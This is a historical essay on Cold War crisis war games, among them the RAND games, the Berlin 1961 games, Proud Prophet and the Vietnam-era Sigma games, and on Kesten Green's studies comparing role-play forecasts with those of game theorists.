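Three later RAND games, which Averch and Lavin described in 1964, are a harder test of the idea that immersion produces restraint. All three were free-form games about crises in Europe in the late 1960s, with a Blue team playing the United States and a Red team playing the Soviet Union. Jones designed their procedures, and they lasted from two afternoons to two weeks. In the longest, the Blue players took the parts of President, Secretary of State, Secretary of Defense and Chief of Staff. The teams behaved in much the same way in all three games and the crises escalated, although the longest game should have been the calmest if immersion were enough to produce restraint.

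In each case the United States had weaker forces in the area but had publicly committed itself to defending it. Blue generally refused to bargain until Red had restored the earlier situation, because anything less would show weakness. Blue began with small steps, hoping to signal its intentions at little risk. When Red matched them, Blue decided that more small steps were useless and took a much larger one. Since each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, some Blue players wanted to appear irrational so that Red could not calculate how far they would go. Red tended to treat such moves as bluffs.

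Averch and Lavin traced part of this behavior to the games' design. The teams could communicate only by formal notes and a hot line, and the control team screened both. Without private conversations, neither side could find out what the other would settle for, and a diplomatic note that came without a military move tended to look weak. In the longest game, Red learned that an important third country was wavering and told the control team it was willing to accept Blue's terms. The control team then changed that country's behavior so that the crisis could continue.

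Averch and Lavin left open whether a real European crisis would escalate as far, though they thought it might escalate more slowly. They knew of no historical crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as stubbornly as the Red teams did. Their memorandum is about method, and they did not state in it whether any team used nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that the nuclear reluctance of 1955 and 1956 had disappeared. But a scenario that put American commitments at stake and ruled out quiet ways to end the crisis had led knowledgeable people at RAND to act with far less caution than Davison described.

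### The Berlin games of 1961

Thomas Schelling found it hard to push players into fighting in the games he ran for the Kennedy administration in September 1961, a few weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall.

According to the Hoover Institution's catalogue entry for *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, the first game ran from September 8 to 11 and was meant to test how the United States should respond to a crisis over Berlin. Two teams of about four, with players from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department, made four moves each, and the control team adjudicated freely. A second game followed at Camp David at the end of the month. Because news of such an exercise could have been damaging at the time, its planners used the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

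The players' restraint in these games is more informative than their restraint in the games of 1955 and 1956, because a crisis over Berlin gave them something to fight about. Control teams in this period also did not see keeping the peace as their job. A veteran of early crisis games told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that control typically threw in "lots of mischief", including misinformation about what the other side was doing.

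The same veteran described a game in which the players had an agreed plan for how to respond to each of three stages of a crisis. The designers wanted to know how much difference these advance decisions would make. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the main effect had been to make the players debate which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before.

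Players who do not want to carry out a threat can deny that the conditions for it have arrived. A formal model can easily miss this. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when the countries follow the grim-trigger strategy, each knows for certain whether the other has accelerated.

### Pauly's study of 26 games

Schelling's players were not unusual in their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) draws on the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some against non-nuclear ones. The players, who included diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists, used nuclear weapons in only two of the games.

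To find out why players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason they gave. Ludvik (2019) reports the counts in *Article Review 120*. A game can appear in more than one row.

| Reason | What players talked about | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| **Practicality** | No military need for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| **Reputation** | Damage to standing at home, abroad or among peers | 8 |
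| **Ethics** | The wrongness of using them | 3 |
| **Precedent** | The value of keeping up the tradition of non-use | 1 |

The record of the games contains few moral reasons for the reluctance to use nuclear weapons, though players may have raised some that were not written down. Yet of 77 participants in the MIT games, 65 percent reported an "extreme" or "intense" degree of emotional involvement.

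Ludvik admires the study but raises two problems that limit what can be learned from the counts. First, he finds roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, for example, the players reported that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited action they faced, and also that nobody could assure them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, although practicality seems to fit as well. Second, deterrence was the only reason given in five games and practicality in one, but reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason, so one cannot tell from the records whether any of those three would be enough to stop a player.

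The other problem is that a decision not to use nuclear weapons means little unless the players had some reason to use them. Pauly's appendix describes one early scenario only as the "Poland crisis". NATO stayed out when Soviet troops suppressed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, and nobody was surprised that it didn't use nuclear weapons. If the game's crisis was similar, the players' restraint is no more surprising. The proportion of two in 26 may therefore overstate their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

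At least one game, DETEX, was designed to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and free of risk as possible. The players acting as American policymakers still never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack. Because this result ran against the game's design, it is better evidence of reluctance than many games in which players had no reason to use nuclear weapons.

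Experience mattered too. Pauly found the elite players much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This is a reason to doubt that student games show how governments would behave, and it gives some support to the idea that real officials would be careful. So does a remark that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, made during the Cuban missile crisis: "This crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are." But he was describing how a crisis felt, and Ludvik points out that players always know their decisions have no real consequences.

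### Proud Prophet

The best-known counterexample to nuclear restraint in games is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon played in 1983. Frank Jones of the US Army War College gives a detailed account in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a 2026 article in War Room. Schelling conceived the game to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, and he directed the control team. Several hundred people took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the highest-level decisions through stand-ins. The Red team used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and the Blue team used NATO's doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war.

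By this account, the game began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, which NATO took four days to trace to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and its allies then invaded, and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When their forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons and the front stabilized, but both sides went on to larger weapons, and then to strategic strikes on military targets that also damaged cities. Each side explained its actions over a hot line, but neither believed the other. By then Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and the European Soviet Union had not been hit. Weinberger then ordered a general nuclear attack, and half a billion people died.

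The public evidence for this story is limited. The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report but heavily redacted it, removing the findings. Frank Jones relied mainly on a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game; a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create it and stood in for Weinberger; and a *New York Times* article by William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber were well placed to know what happened, but outsiders cannot check their accounts against the record of play.

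Accounts also disagree about what kind of exercise it was. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a description in which Schelling put forward many separate scenarios. NATO and China each took part in some but not others, and in some the United States attacked first. If that description is correct, the reported half a billion deaths may come from only one of several scenarios, so the catastrophic outcome is better established than the events that led to it.

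Even if the single sequence is accurate, it contradicts Pauly less than it seems to. Blue followed the stages of NATO's doctrine in order, from direct defense to deliberate escalation to general nuclear response, so the game showed where the plan led if people carried it out. The invasion was also succeeding by the time Weinberger first used nuclear weapons. When players used nuclear weapons in the games from Pauly's period, they likewise did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and they regretted it afterward.

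Proud Prophet is more damaging to Emery's argument. Probably few games have immersed such senior people so thoroughly, yet immersion did not stop the Secretary of Defense from using nuclear weapons in the game. Its effect came later, when, according to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey discarded several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. They also came to see that planners had been wrong to expect the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire after limited strikes, since in the game it retaliated massively. Davison had seen players change their minds about real policy in the same way in the 1950s.

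*Nuclear War Games* (2024) attributes such outcomes to the lack of a natural stopping point once nuclear weapons enter a conventional war. Players do sometimes stop, however. The same post discusses a US-China war game that left out ethics and wider politics. Three of its 15 runs ended in general nuclear war.

### Why the players held back

Strategic caution is the best-supported explanation for the players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation and doubts about military usefulness were the reasons players gave most often, and the only ones that ever appeared alone in Pauly's records. Caution also explains why players sometimes did use the weapons, since it depends on the situation. A player with nothing to gain from a nuclear attack will not launch one, but a player whose army is collapsing may decide that the attack is worth the risk of retaliation. If this explanation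 is right, the players behaved roughly as a formal model would have them behave, and the games mainly corrected the modelers' mistaken payoffs, such as the reward for striking first that was built into the mathematicians' game.

Steering by the control team cannot explain all of the restraint, because in several games the team pushed against it. Control kept a crisis going at RAND when Red wanted to settle, and the designers of DETEX tried hard to persuade players to use tactical nuclear weapons. Bloomfield also observed that an exercise gathers a momentum its directors did not plan. Steering is harder to rule out in the games of 1955 and 1956. The referees could reject any move they thought infeasible, and a nuclear war in the first week would have cut short the month of discussion about alliances that the organizers wanted.

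Fear of looking reckless in front of colleagues is a plausible explanation for the players' reluctance, but it is hard to isolate. The players were often officials or analysts with careers to protect, and they made their decisions in small groups and had to explain them afterward. Pauly's reputation category combines this fear with concern for the country's standing, which is a form of strategic caution. Weinberger hid his part in Proud Prophet partly because he thought the players would behave differently if they knew about it. But Davison's players had been bold in print, where their colleagues could read them, and became cautious only when they had to decide. Researchers could separate personal fear from strategic caution by letting some players decide anonymously. Replacing the players with language models would not separate the two. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda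 and Reddie, 2026) notes that recent experiments with such models in simulated nuclear crises have produced alarming headlines.

The remaining possible explanation for the restraint is moral aversion. Ludvik considers the scarcity of moral talk a solid reason to doubt that most policymakers shared a nuclear taboo. Emery replies that people kept their moral concerns to themselves because the professional language of nuclear strategy made voicing them seem emotional and inexpert. He cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who found that weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory constantly thought about the ethics of their work in private, each convinced that the others did not. This is a fair answer to Ludvik, but if moral feeling leaves no trace in the transcripts, the transcripts cannot be used to show that it caused the restraint.

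People at RAND could also feel horror without a realistic game. Jim Lipp, a RAND analyst, calculated that using hydrogen bombs in Europe would kill nearly two million people in the best case. The result nearly made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project, even though he had been doing arithmetic, the kind of abstract work that Emery thinks dulls the moral sense.

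## The Sigma games on Vietnam and the dispute over what crisis games can prove

The Pentagon's Sigma games on Southeast Asia, which ran from 1962 to 1967, can be checked against events, unlike the Berlin games and Proud Prophet, which depicted wars that never took place. In two Sigma games, held in April and September 1964, players representing Washington bombed North Vietnam and players representing Hanoi refused to yield. In March 1965 the Johnson administration began a real, gradually intensifying bombing campaign, and Hanoi refused to yield, as the players had. Schneider and Ganz, in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024), found that the lesson hardly changed from game to game.

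### The two games of 1964

By early 1964 South Vietnam, an American ally, was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. President Johnson had told his planners to be ready, at 30 days' notice, to begin "graduated overt military pressure" on the North, including air strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's gaming agency designed Sigma I to explore whether such strikes could keep South Vietnam from collapsing.

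The archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played communist China. Most players were officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, recalled in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Blue included "some true believers in victory through airpower".

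Blue bombed the North. Red suffered heavy damage and increased its military pressure on the South. By July 22, 1964, in the game, Ho Chi Minh had flown to New York in peasant dress and shown United Nations delegates pictures, some apparently faked, of civilians killed by American bombs. At the end of the game, Blue's two main remaining options were to greatly expand the war against the North and risk bringing in China, or to start backing down and lose credibility.

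Sigma II followed in September with only a Blue and a Red team. This time the players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; his brother William, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force. *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion of the series, gives some of the game's dates. In the game, Marines landed at Da Nang on February 26, 1965, and American aircraft struck the North on April 2. By April 15 Blue had found no evidence that Hanoi was halting its offensive, despite watching constantly for it. The Viet Cong had immediately become more active, and the previously dormant communists in Laos had joined in. Ford described the outcome as depressing, like that of Sigma I.

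Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, drew on an account by Robert Johnson, a former State Department official. According to Johnson, General Earle Wheeler, one of the most senior U.S. soldiers, led the team that played Hanoi in a game late in the summer of 1964. Johnson said Wheeler made it clear that he would not have given in if he had been in Hanoi's place.

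### The reasoning behind the real bombing

Walt Rostow, who directed policy planning at the State Department, made the main argument for bombing. Early in 1964 he argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make Hanoi order the Viet Cong to cut back. Ho Chi Minh, he wrote, "has an industrial complex to protect" and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose.

Rostow's argument works like a small formal model. Hanoi has to choose between supporting the war and keeping its factories, and each raid adds to its losses until a rational government would give up the war. The argument fails if Hanoi values control of the South more than everything bombers can destroy. A group of intelligence officers led by Robert Johnson examined the proposal in March 1964 and raised this as their main objection. They judged that Hanoi cared most about extending its control to all of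 Vietnam, so it would persevere and meet American escalation with its own. A later intelligence panel added that most North Vietnamese lived in more or less self-sufficient villages, where bombing would not greatly affect daily life.

Each raid in a gradual bombing campaign was meant to send a message. A small attack would show resolve while leaving the threat of something worse, and Hanoi was expected to heed the warning. William Bundy wrote of setting up a "common law pattern" of bombing. H.R. McMaster, who wrote a history of these decisions, told the Hoover panel that Bundy expected Ho Chi Minh to respond as the "reasonable man" of English law would. The Joint Chiefs thought the way to send a message was to hit as hard as possible. In November 1964, a group under William Bundy set out three choices: isolated reprisals, a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing, and a "slow squeeze"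 of graduated strikes, which the administration chose.

At the panel, the historian Mark Moyar named Thomas Schelling as the most influential source of this idea. If Moyar is right, Schelling, a leading defender of crisis games, also helped inspire the strategy that failed in the best-known of those games.

### Why the result changed little

At least one senior official, Under Secretary of State George Ball, used the result. He asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why they were considering air strikes "in the face of a recently played war game" that had shown the tactic to be ineffective. Ford found no sign that Ball got an answer.

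Other officials attacked the games. On the last day of Sigma I, LeMay furiously claimed that somebody had rigged it. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64*, a 2009 post on the blog A Horse of Peas, quotes a passage by McMaster saying that Bundy found the conclusions "too harsh". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, complained that the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. RAND's mathematicians had wanted to keep players' intuition out of their Cold War Game for much the same reason.

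Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went further than McNamara, but Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them.

A deeper problem was that the games offered no alternative to officials who rejected the bombing. Johnson admitted that his own study group couldn't suggest any strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement, which they expected to end in a communist takeover, so they felt they had no alternative. Many believed in the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell, much of Asia would follow. Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the panel, pointed out that most of the Sigma games assumed the domino theory was true. An official who accepted it could believe the game's bleak result and still prefer to bomb, because bombing would probably fail but defeat seemed certain without it.

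Schneider suspects that the games also helped to postpone the argument until after the election of November 1964. William Bundy later described the planning in the spring of 1964 as "an emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. The next game on bombing, Sigma II-65, began on July 26, 1965, days after the meetings at which Johnson decided to send large numbers of troops. Its organizers had planned a discussion of several hours with senior officials, but it lasted only 30 minutes.

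### How much the games got right

Several events in the games closely resemble what happened later, but others don't.

| In the games | In reality |
|---|---|
| American bombing fails to make Hanoi yield (both 1964 games) | The same |
| Marines land at Da Nang on February 26, 1965 (Sigma II-64) | They landed on March 8, 1965 |
| Ho Chi Minh speaks at the United Nations in July 1964 (Sigma I-64) | He never did |
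| Bombing brings China into the war (1965 game) | China sent support troops but did not intervene as it had in Korea |

The date of the Marine landing is the most striking match, but probably the least informative. Several players in Sigma II were officials who helped plan the real war, and the armed forces already had plans for an air offensive, so it is not very surprising that the players did in September roughly what their government did the following March. The match does suggest that a game can show what officials will do if they play themselves.

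Hanoi's refusal to yield is a more impressive match, because Americans played Hanoi. But Robert Johnson's group had written the same forecast about three weeks before Sigma I, without a game. Intelligence officers were also well represented on the Sigma I teams, so the game may have repeated their judgment instead of confirming it independently. Schneider suggested to the panel that a RAND study of Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which found them highly motivated, had influenced some Red players and the control team. But according to the chronology Mai Elliott gave at the same event, RAND briefed its findings to the Pentagon only after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes in August 1964, which was too late to affect Sigma I.

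Red teams had also been unusually stubborn in Averch and Lavin's three European games. If players who represent an enemy tend not to back down, their games will correctly predict the behavior of an enemy as determined as North Vietnam but overestimate the resolve of a more cautious one. We therefore can't tell from one correct result whether the Red players judged Hanoi well or were just stubborn in the way Red teams generally are.

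The games also didn't settle the argument between the civilians and the Joint Chiefs. Moyar objects that they mostly examined graduated pressure and hardly tried heavy bombing or an invasion of the North. Schneider and Ganz quote the director of a 1964 game, who wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. That comment doesn't cover an all-out American air campaign. Schneider and Ganz say the games left John McCone, the director of the CIA, less confident in bombing. But McCone's former assistant told Ford that in late 1964 and early 1965 McCone wanted any bombing to be sudden and large-scale. The same result could be used to argue for withdrawal or for a much heavier attack.

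The best-known prediction is also the hardest to trace. McMaster wrote that Sigma I ended after five years of fighting, with half a million American troops in South Vietnam, and the Hoover Institution (2024) notes that actual troop numbers reached that level by the end of 1967. But Sigma I had only two moves, the games usually covered two to four months, and in Ford's account it ended with Blue still deciding whether to expand the war. The figure may be a projection someone made at the end of the game, or it may come from another game in the series.

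Two CIA officers who had played in Sigma I thought it had been too favorable to the case for bombing. In a memo to McCone, they criticized "facile assumptions" that attacks on the North would weaken its support for the war or make it call off the Viet Cong, most of whose strength came from within the South. They also thought the game had seriously underestimated the effect of opinion in Congress, among the American public and abroad. LeMay and the CIA officers therefore accused the same game of opposite biases. The game may still have been biased, but their disagreement shows how hard it was, even for people who had watched it, to agree on which assumptions had produced the result.

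### The games that nobody recalls

Sigma is famous because of what happened afterward. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965), the government usually held senior or cabinet-level games three or four times a year. At that rate, it would have held about twenty during the six years of the Sigma series, plus games for less senior players. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS -- War Games, Vol. 4*, a folder in President Johnson's files, covers games from 1965 and 1966 on subjects including nuclear weapons, India, Pakistan and China. Few people outside the field have heard of these games, and nobody seems to have compared their results with later events.

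Suppose an agency runs 20 games and each has a one-in-ten chance of resembling later events by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Historians will write about that game and not the other 19. These numbers are invented, but any large collection of games is likely to contain a few impressive successes, whether or not games forecast well.

The games played before the Second World War show the same problem. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that the Naval War College had gamed the war with Japan so thoroughly that nothing in it surprised him except kamikaze attacks. His remark is good evidence that the games covered a wide range of possibilities. But that range presumably included many events that never happened, and an officer in 1940 had no way of telling which of the possibilities would occur.

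Many games can never be counted as successes or failures, because the crisis they simulate may not occur or the government may change its policy, perhaps because of the game. If Johnson had read the Sigma reports and withdrawn from Vietnam, nobody would now know that the reports had been right about the bombing.

Schneider warned the panel not to judge a game by whether its forecast came true. She said the Sigma players and controllers had mostly "hunched in the correct direction", and that the same game played another hundred or two hundred times might have produced very different outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with her article of two weeks earlier, in which she and Ganz stressed how consistent the results were across different scenarios, rules and players. Consistent results from several games are better evidence than the result of one, but Blue tried to win by bombing in every game,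 the same agency ran them all, and by the summer of 1965 the players could follow the real war in the newspapers.

### Levine's doubts and Schelling's reply

In the year of the two Sigma games, three people at RAND argued about whether such games could prove anything. Robert Levine attacked crisis gaming, and Schelling and William Jones defended it, in drafts they exchanged through RAND's internal mail. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because he thought the issues were still relevant.

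Levine's basic complaint was that a game produces one invented story. A second post, A Horse of Peas (2007), summarizes why he thought such a story can mislead. People who spend days in a scenario start to find it more real than the possibilities they did not explore, so they mistake a plausible outcome for a probable one. The story also combines "ersatz history", a future that the designers made up, with "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they represent. Levine thought these biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. He also warned that readers will probably take a game's write-up for a confirmed conclusion about policy if it sounds like one.

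Jones replied to the point about invented history that a designer could start from that day's newspapers and add only future weapons, since disputes such as those between Israel and its neighbors, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, were likely to last for years. He considered this method imperfect but better than some others, such as refighting the last war.

Levine's objection about people applies more strongly to Sigma than his objection about history. The scenarios began only months in the future, in a conflict already under way. In Sigma II, several players on the American side held the kind of office they were portraying, but no North Vietnamese leader took part, and the main question was what Hanoi would do.

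Schelling defended games by describing what happens when two groups plan separately. He defined a game as having at least two centers of decision, neither of which can listen to the other's arguments or know everything the other has decided. This separation produces bargaining, threats, misunderstanding and uncertainty about what the other side has already done. A single analyst can imagine a misunderstanding, but he already knows what both sides mean. Schelling later extended this idea from messages to moves, remarking that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

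He compared a signal to a face hidden in a picture. The person who drew the face can't judge how hard it is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, officials who order the bombing of a bridge to show restraint know what they mean by it, so they are badly placed to judge whether an enemy will see restraint.

In the 1987 essay that Conversable Economist quotes, Schelling argued that actions are sometimes clearer than words and described the American raid on torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 as "potent diplomacy". Moyar told the Hoover panel that North Vietnam took the small scale of the raid as a sign of American weakness and stepped up its efforts. If Moyar is right, Schelling misjudged how obvious the message was, the mistake he thought games could help correct.

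In the Sigma games, Blue bombed to show resolve and looked for signs that Red had understood. The Red players were Americans, some of whom knew the theory behind the bombing, so they should have found the message easier to read than Hanoi would. They still did not back down. That was a good reason to doubt that Hanoi would respond as planned, although the players may have understood the message and decided that Hanoi would ignore it.

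### Discovering a possibility and estimating its likelihood

Levine and Schelling disagreed partly because they had different uses of a game in mind. Schelling wanted to use games to discover moves and misunderstandings that an analyst would miss. Levine worried that people would treat what happened in a game as evidence of what would happen in the world, a use that requires an estimate of likelihood.

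A single game can be enough to discover a possibility. If a Red team thinks of sending Ho Chi Minh to New York, planners can consider how they would respond, even if another team would have done something else. Running more games gives unlikely ideas more chances to appear. An idea that one group in ten would think of has an 88 percent chance of coming up at least once in 20 games. Lucky forecasts also become more likely with more games, so one correct forecast in a long series proves little about whether games can predict events.

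Estimating how likely a scenario is to lead to escalation requires playing it repeatedly. Suppose that probability is fixed. If the scenario is played only once and escalates, a probability as low as 5 percent is still consistent with the result by the usual statistical standard. If ten out of ten independent games escalate, any probability below about 74 percent is hard to believe. Even then, the estimate applies to games with the same scenario and similar control teams and players, not to real governments.

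Shubik and Brewer reported in 1971 the complaint that nobody can replicate a free-form game. This is a bigger problem for estimating how likely an outcome is than for discovering what might happen, because it is unclear what a count of outcomes would measure if nobody can hold the scenario and the rulings constant.

RAND later tried to make a crisis game more repeatable. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) described games that had a system for recording play and could be rerun with one important variable changed. They noted that traditional political-military games did not usually have to meet these requirements.

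The Sigma games revealed less, by Schelling's standard, than their reputation suggests, because Johnson's study group had already written down that Hanoi would escalate in reply, that the United States might struggle to find a graceful way out, and that opposition at home could grow. Officials in 1964 lacked a reason to think these outcomes likely enough to justify changing course, and two games that many of them distrusted could not provide one. To learn how well such games forecast decisions, researchers would have to run role-plays of many conflicts, record every result, and compare them all with what the real parties decided.

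## A forecasting test of role-players against game theorists

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), Kesten Green, a management researcher in New Zealand, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a real conflict would decide: asking people for their unaided judgment, asking game theorists, and having students role-play the parties. Most of the conflicts were pay disputes, takeovers and other business conflicts. In the role-playing method, which Green later called "simulated interaction", the decision the role-players reach is the forecast.

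Green had found almost no earlier evidence on how well game theory predicts real conflicts. He e-mailed 474 game theorists to ask for some and got 18 replies, of which several were automatic and none contained substantial evidence. Researchers had more often compared the theory's predictions with what people did in role-plays and laboratory games.

Green did have an anecdote in favor of role-playing. When New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the rival companies. The outcome contradicted the executives' beliefs so strongly that the company ignored it. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Like the Sigma games, this is a single case that people remembered because the prediction came true, so it is weak evidence of how often role-plays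 are right.

### How the test worked

Green used six real conflicts. He or J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had written a description of each from press reports, books, a documentary or interviews. Each description stopped before the outcome, and most disguised the parties. Each also came with descriptions of the roles and a list of three to six possible decisions. Someone choosing at random would have been right 27 percent of the time on average.

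The unaided judges, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also e-mailed the material to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back forecasts. The game theorists could take as long as they liked, and they knew he would publish their names but not who made which forecast.

The role-players were mostly students too. Each read a single role, adopted it, and only then read about the conflict. They formed groups with one player for each role, and could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the description. They held meetings and private conversations until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. If time ran out, they recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

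One of the conflicts, which Green called Zenith Investment, took place inside British Steel. A committee of managers had to decide whether to buy no new steel plants, one or two. Green had groups of ten students play the committee's members and encouraged them to talk informally before the chairman called the meeting. Ten of the 17 groups chose to buy two plants, as the real managers had. Most of the game theorists expected the managers to buy none, and only four of 18 correctly predicted two.

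### A dispute over the Euphrates

The conflict most like a political-military game comes from a second study, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq, a dry country that depended almost entirely on the river. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, troops gathered on the border, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides together to mediate.

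Participants chose among three outcomes: Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water. Nine of the ten role-playing groups reached that outcome, and six of the eight game theorists and about half of the 35 unaided judges predicted it.

The role-players forecast this crisis well, but with so few forecasts, the gap between nine out of ten and six out of eight could easily be luck. The crisis, which is the only dispute between governments in Green's studies, is therefore weak evidence that role-players forecast such disputes better than game theorists do.

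### The results

In the first study, role-players were right in 64 percent of their forecasts, game theorists in 37 percent and unaided judges in 28 percent. The 2005 paper added three conflicts and dropped one, for a total of eight. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in parentheses. The averages weight each conflict equally.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
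|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
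| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| **Average** | **28** | **31 (354)** | **31 (101)** | **62 (105)** |

The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 256. 492 participants produced the 105 role-play forecasts, according to Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), while 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts.

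These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for novice role-players.

Role-playing was much more reliable when several groups took part. Their most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while a single role-play was wrong nearly four times in ten. The game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three of the eight conflicts.

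The conflict that Green dropped concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about a harmful product called Panalba. It was the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, had proposed leaving it out because the board's opponents, the consumers, were not in the room, so the parties did not interact. The reason is sensible, and Armstrong had argued before the study that role-playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact. But Green dropped Panalba after the results were known. Including it would raise the game theorists' average to 37 percent and the role-players' to 63, which is still a large gap.

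### Did the game theorists use game theory?

The most serious objection to Green's conclusion is that he may have tested the judgment of game theorists rather than game theory itself. In the first study, the game theorists spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, including ten minutes of reading. That is enough time to make an informed guess, but not to build and check a model of an unfamiliar dispute.

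Green asked the game theorists how they had arrived at each forecast, and had five economics students who had taken game theory courses rate the answers from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.6 for knowledge of game theory and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts with a knowledge rating of at least 3 were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest. This difference could be due to chance, but more use of the theory might have helped. In 2005 Green conceded that there was no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model, and suggested a study that would require game theorists to provide one.

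Several of those who declined to take part said they could not or should not make such forecasts. One wanted to know more about the parties' preferences and the institutions around them. Another said that what happens depends on the players' psychology, while his work was to help one player act optimally. Only 18 people gave such reasons, while 72 said they were too busy.

Some evidence suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. Game theorists who spent longer were no more accurate, and neither were those with more experience. In the first study, nine of the 12 who answered a follow-up question said that more time would not have changed their forecasts. But comparing forecasts that took 20 minutes with ones that took 50 cannot show what a month of modeling would achieve.

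Green's results are therefore a reason to distrust a game theorist's quick opinion about what the US or Chinese government will do, but they are much weaker evidence against a formal model such as Abraham and colleagues'. A forecaster using that model would still have to estimate how governments see the payoffs, and Green's descriptions gave the game theorists no numbers for these payoffs.

### Were the conflicts a fair choice?

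Two of the commentaries that the journal published with Green's first paper, one by Erev, Roth and colleagues and one by Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict. Green responded with the 2005 study. He found five pieces of research that had applied game theory to real conflicts, identified the types of conflict that the researchers considered suitable for it, and added three conflicts of those types: the dispute over the Euphrates, the telephone takeover and the pay grievance. On these three, the game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 percent, while the role-players' accuracy was 63 percent.

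This is a reasonable answer, although Green rather than the game theorists decided which conflicts suited them. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest some and got no response.

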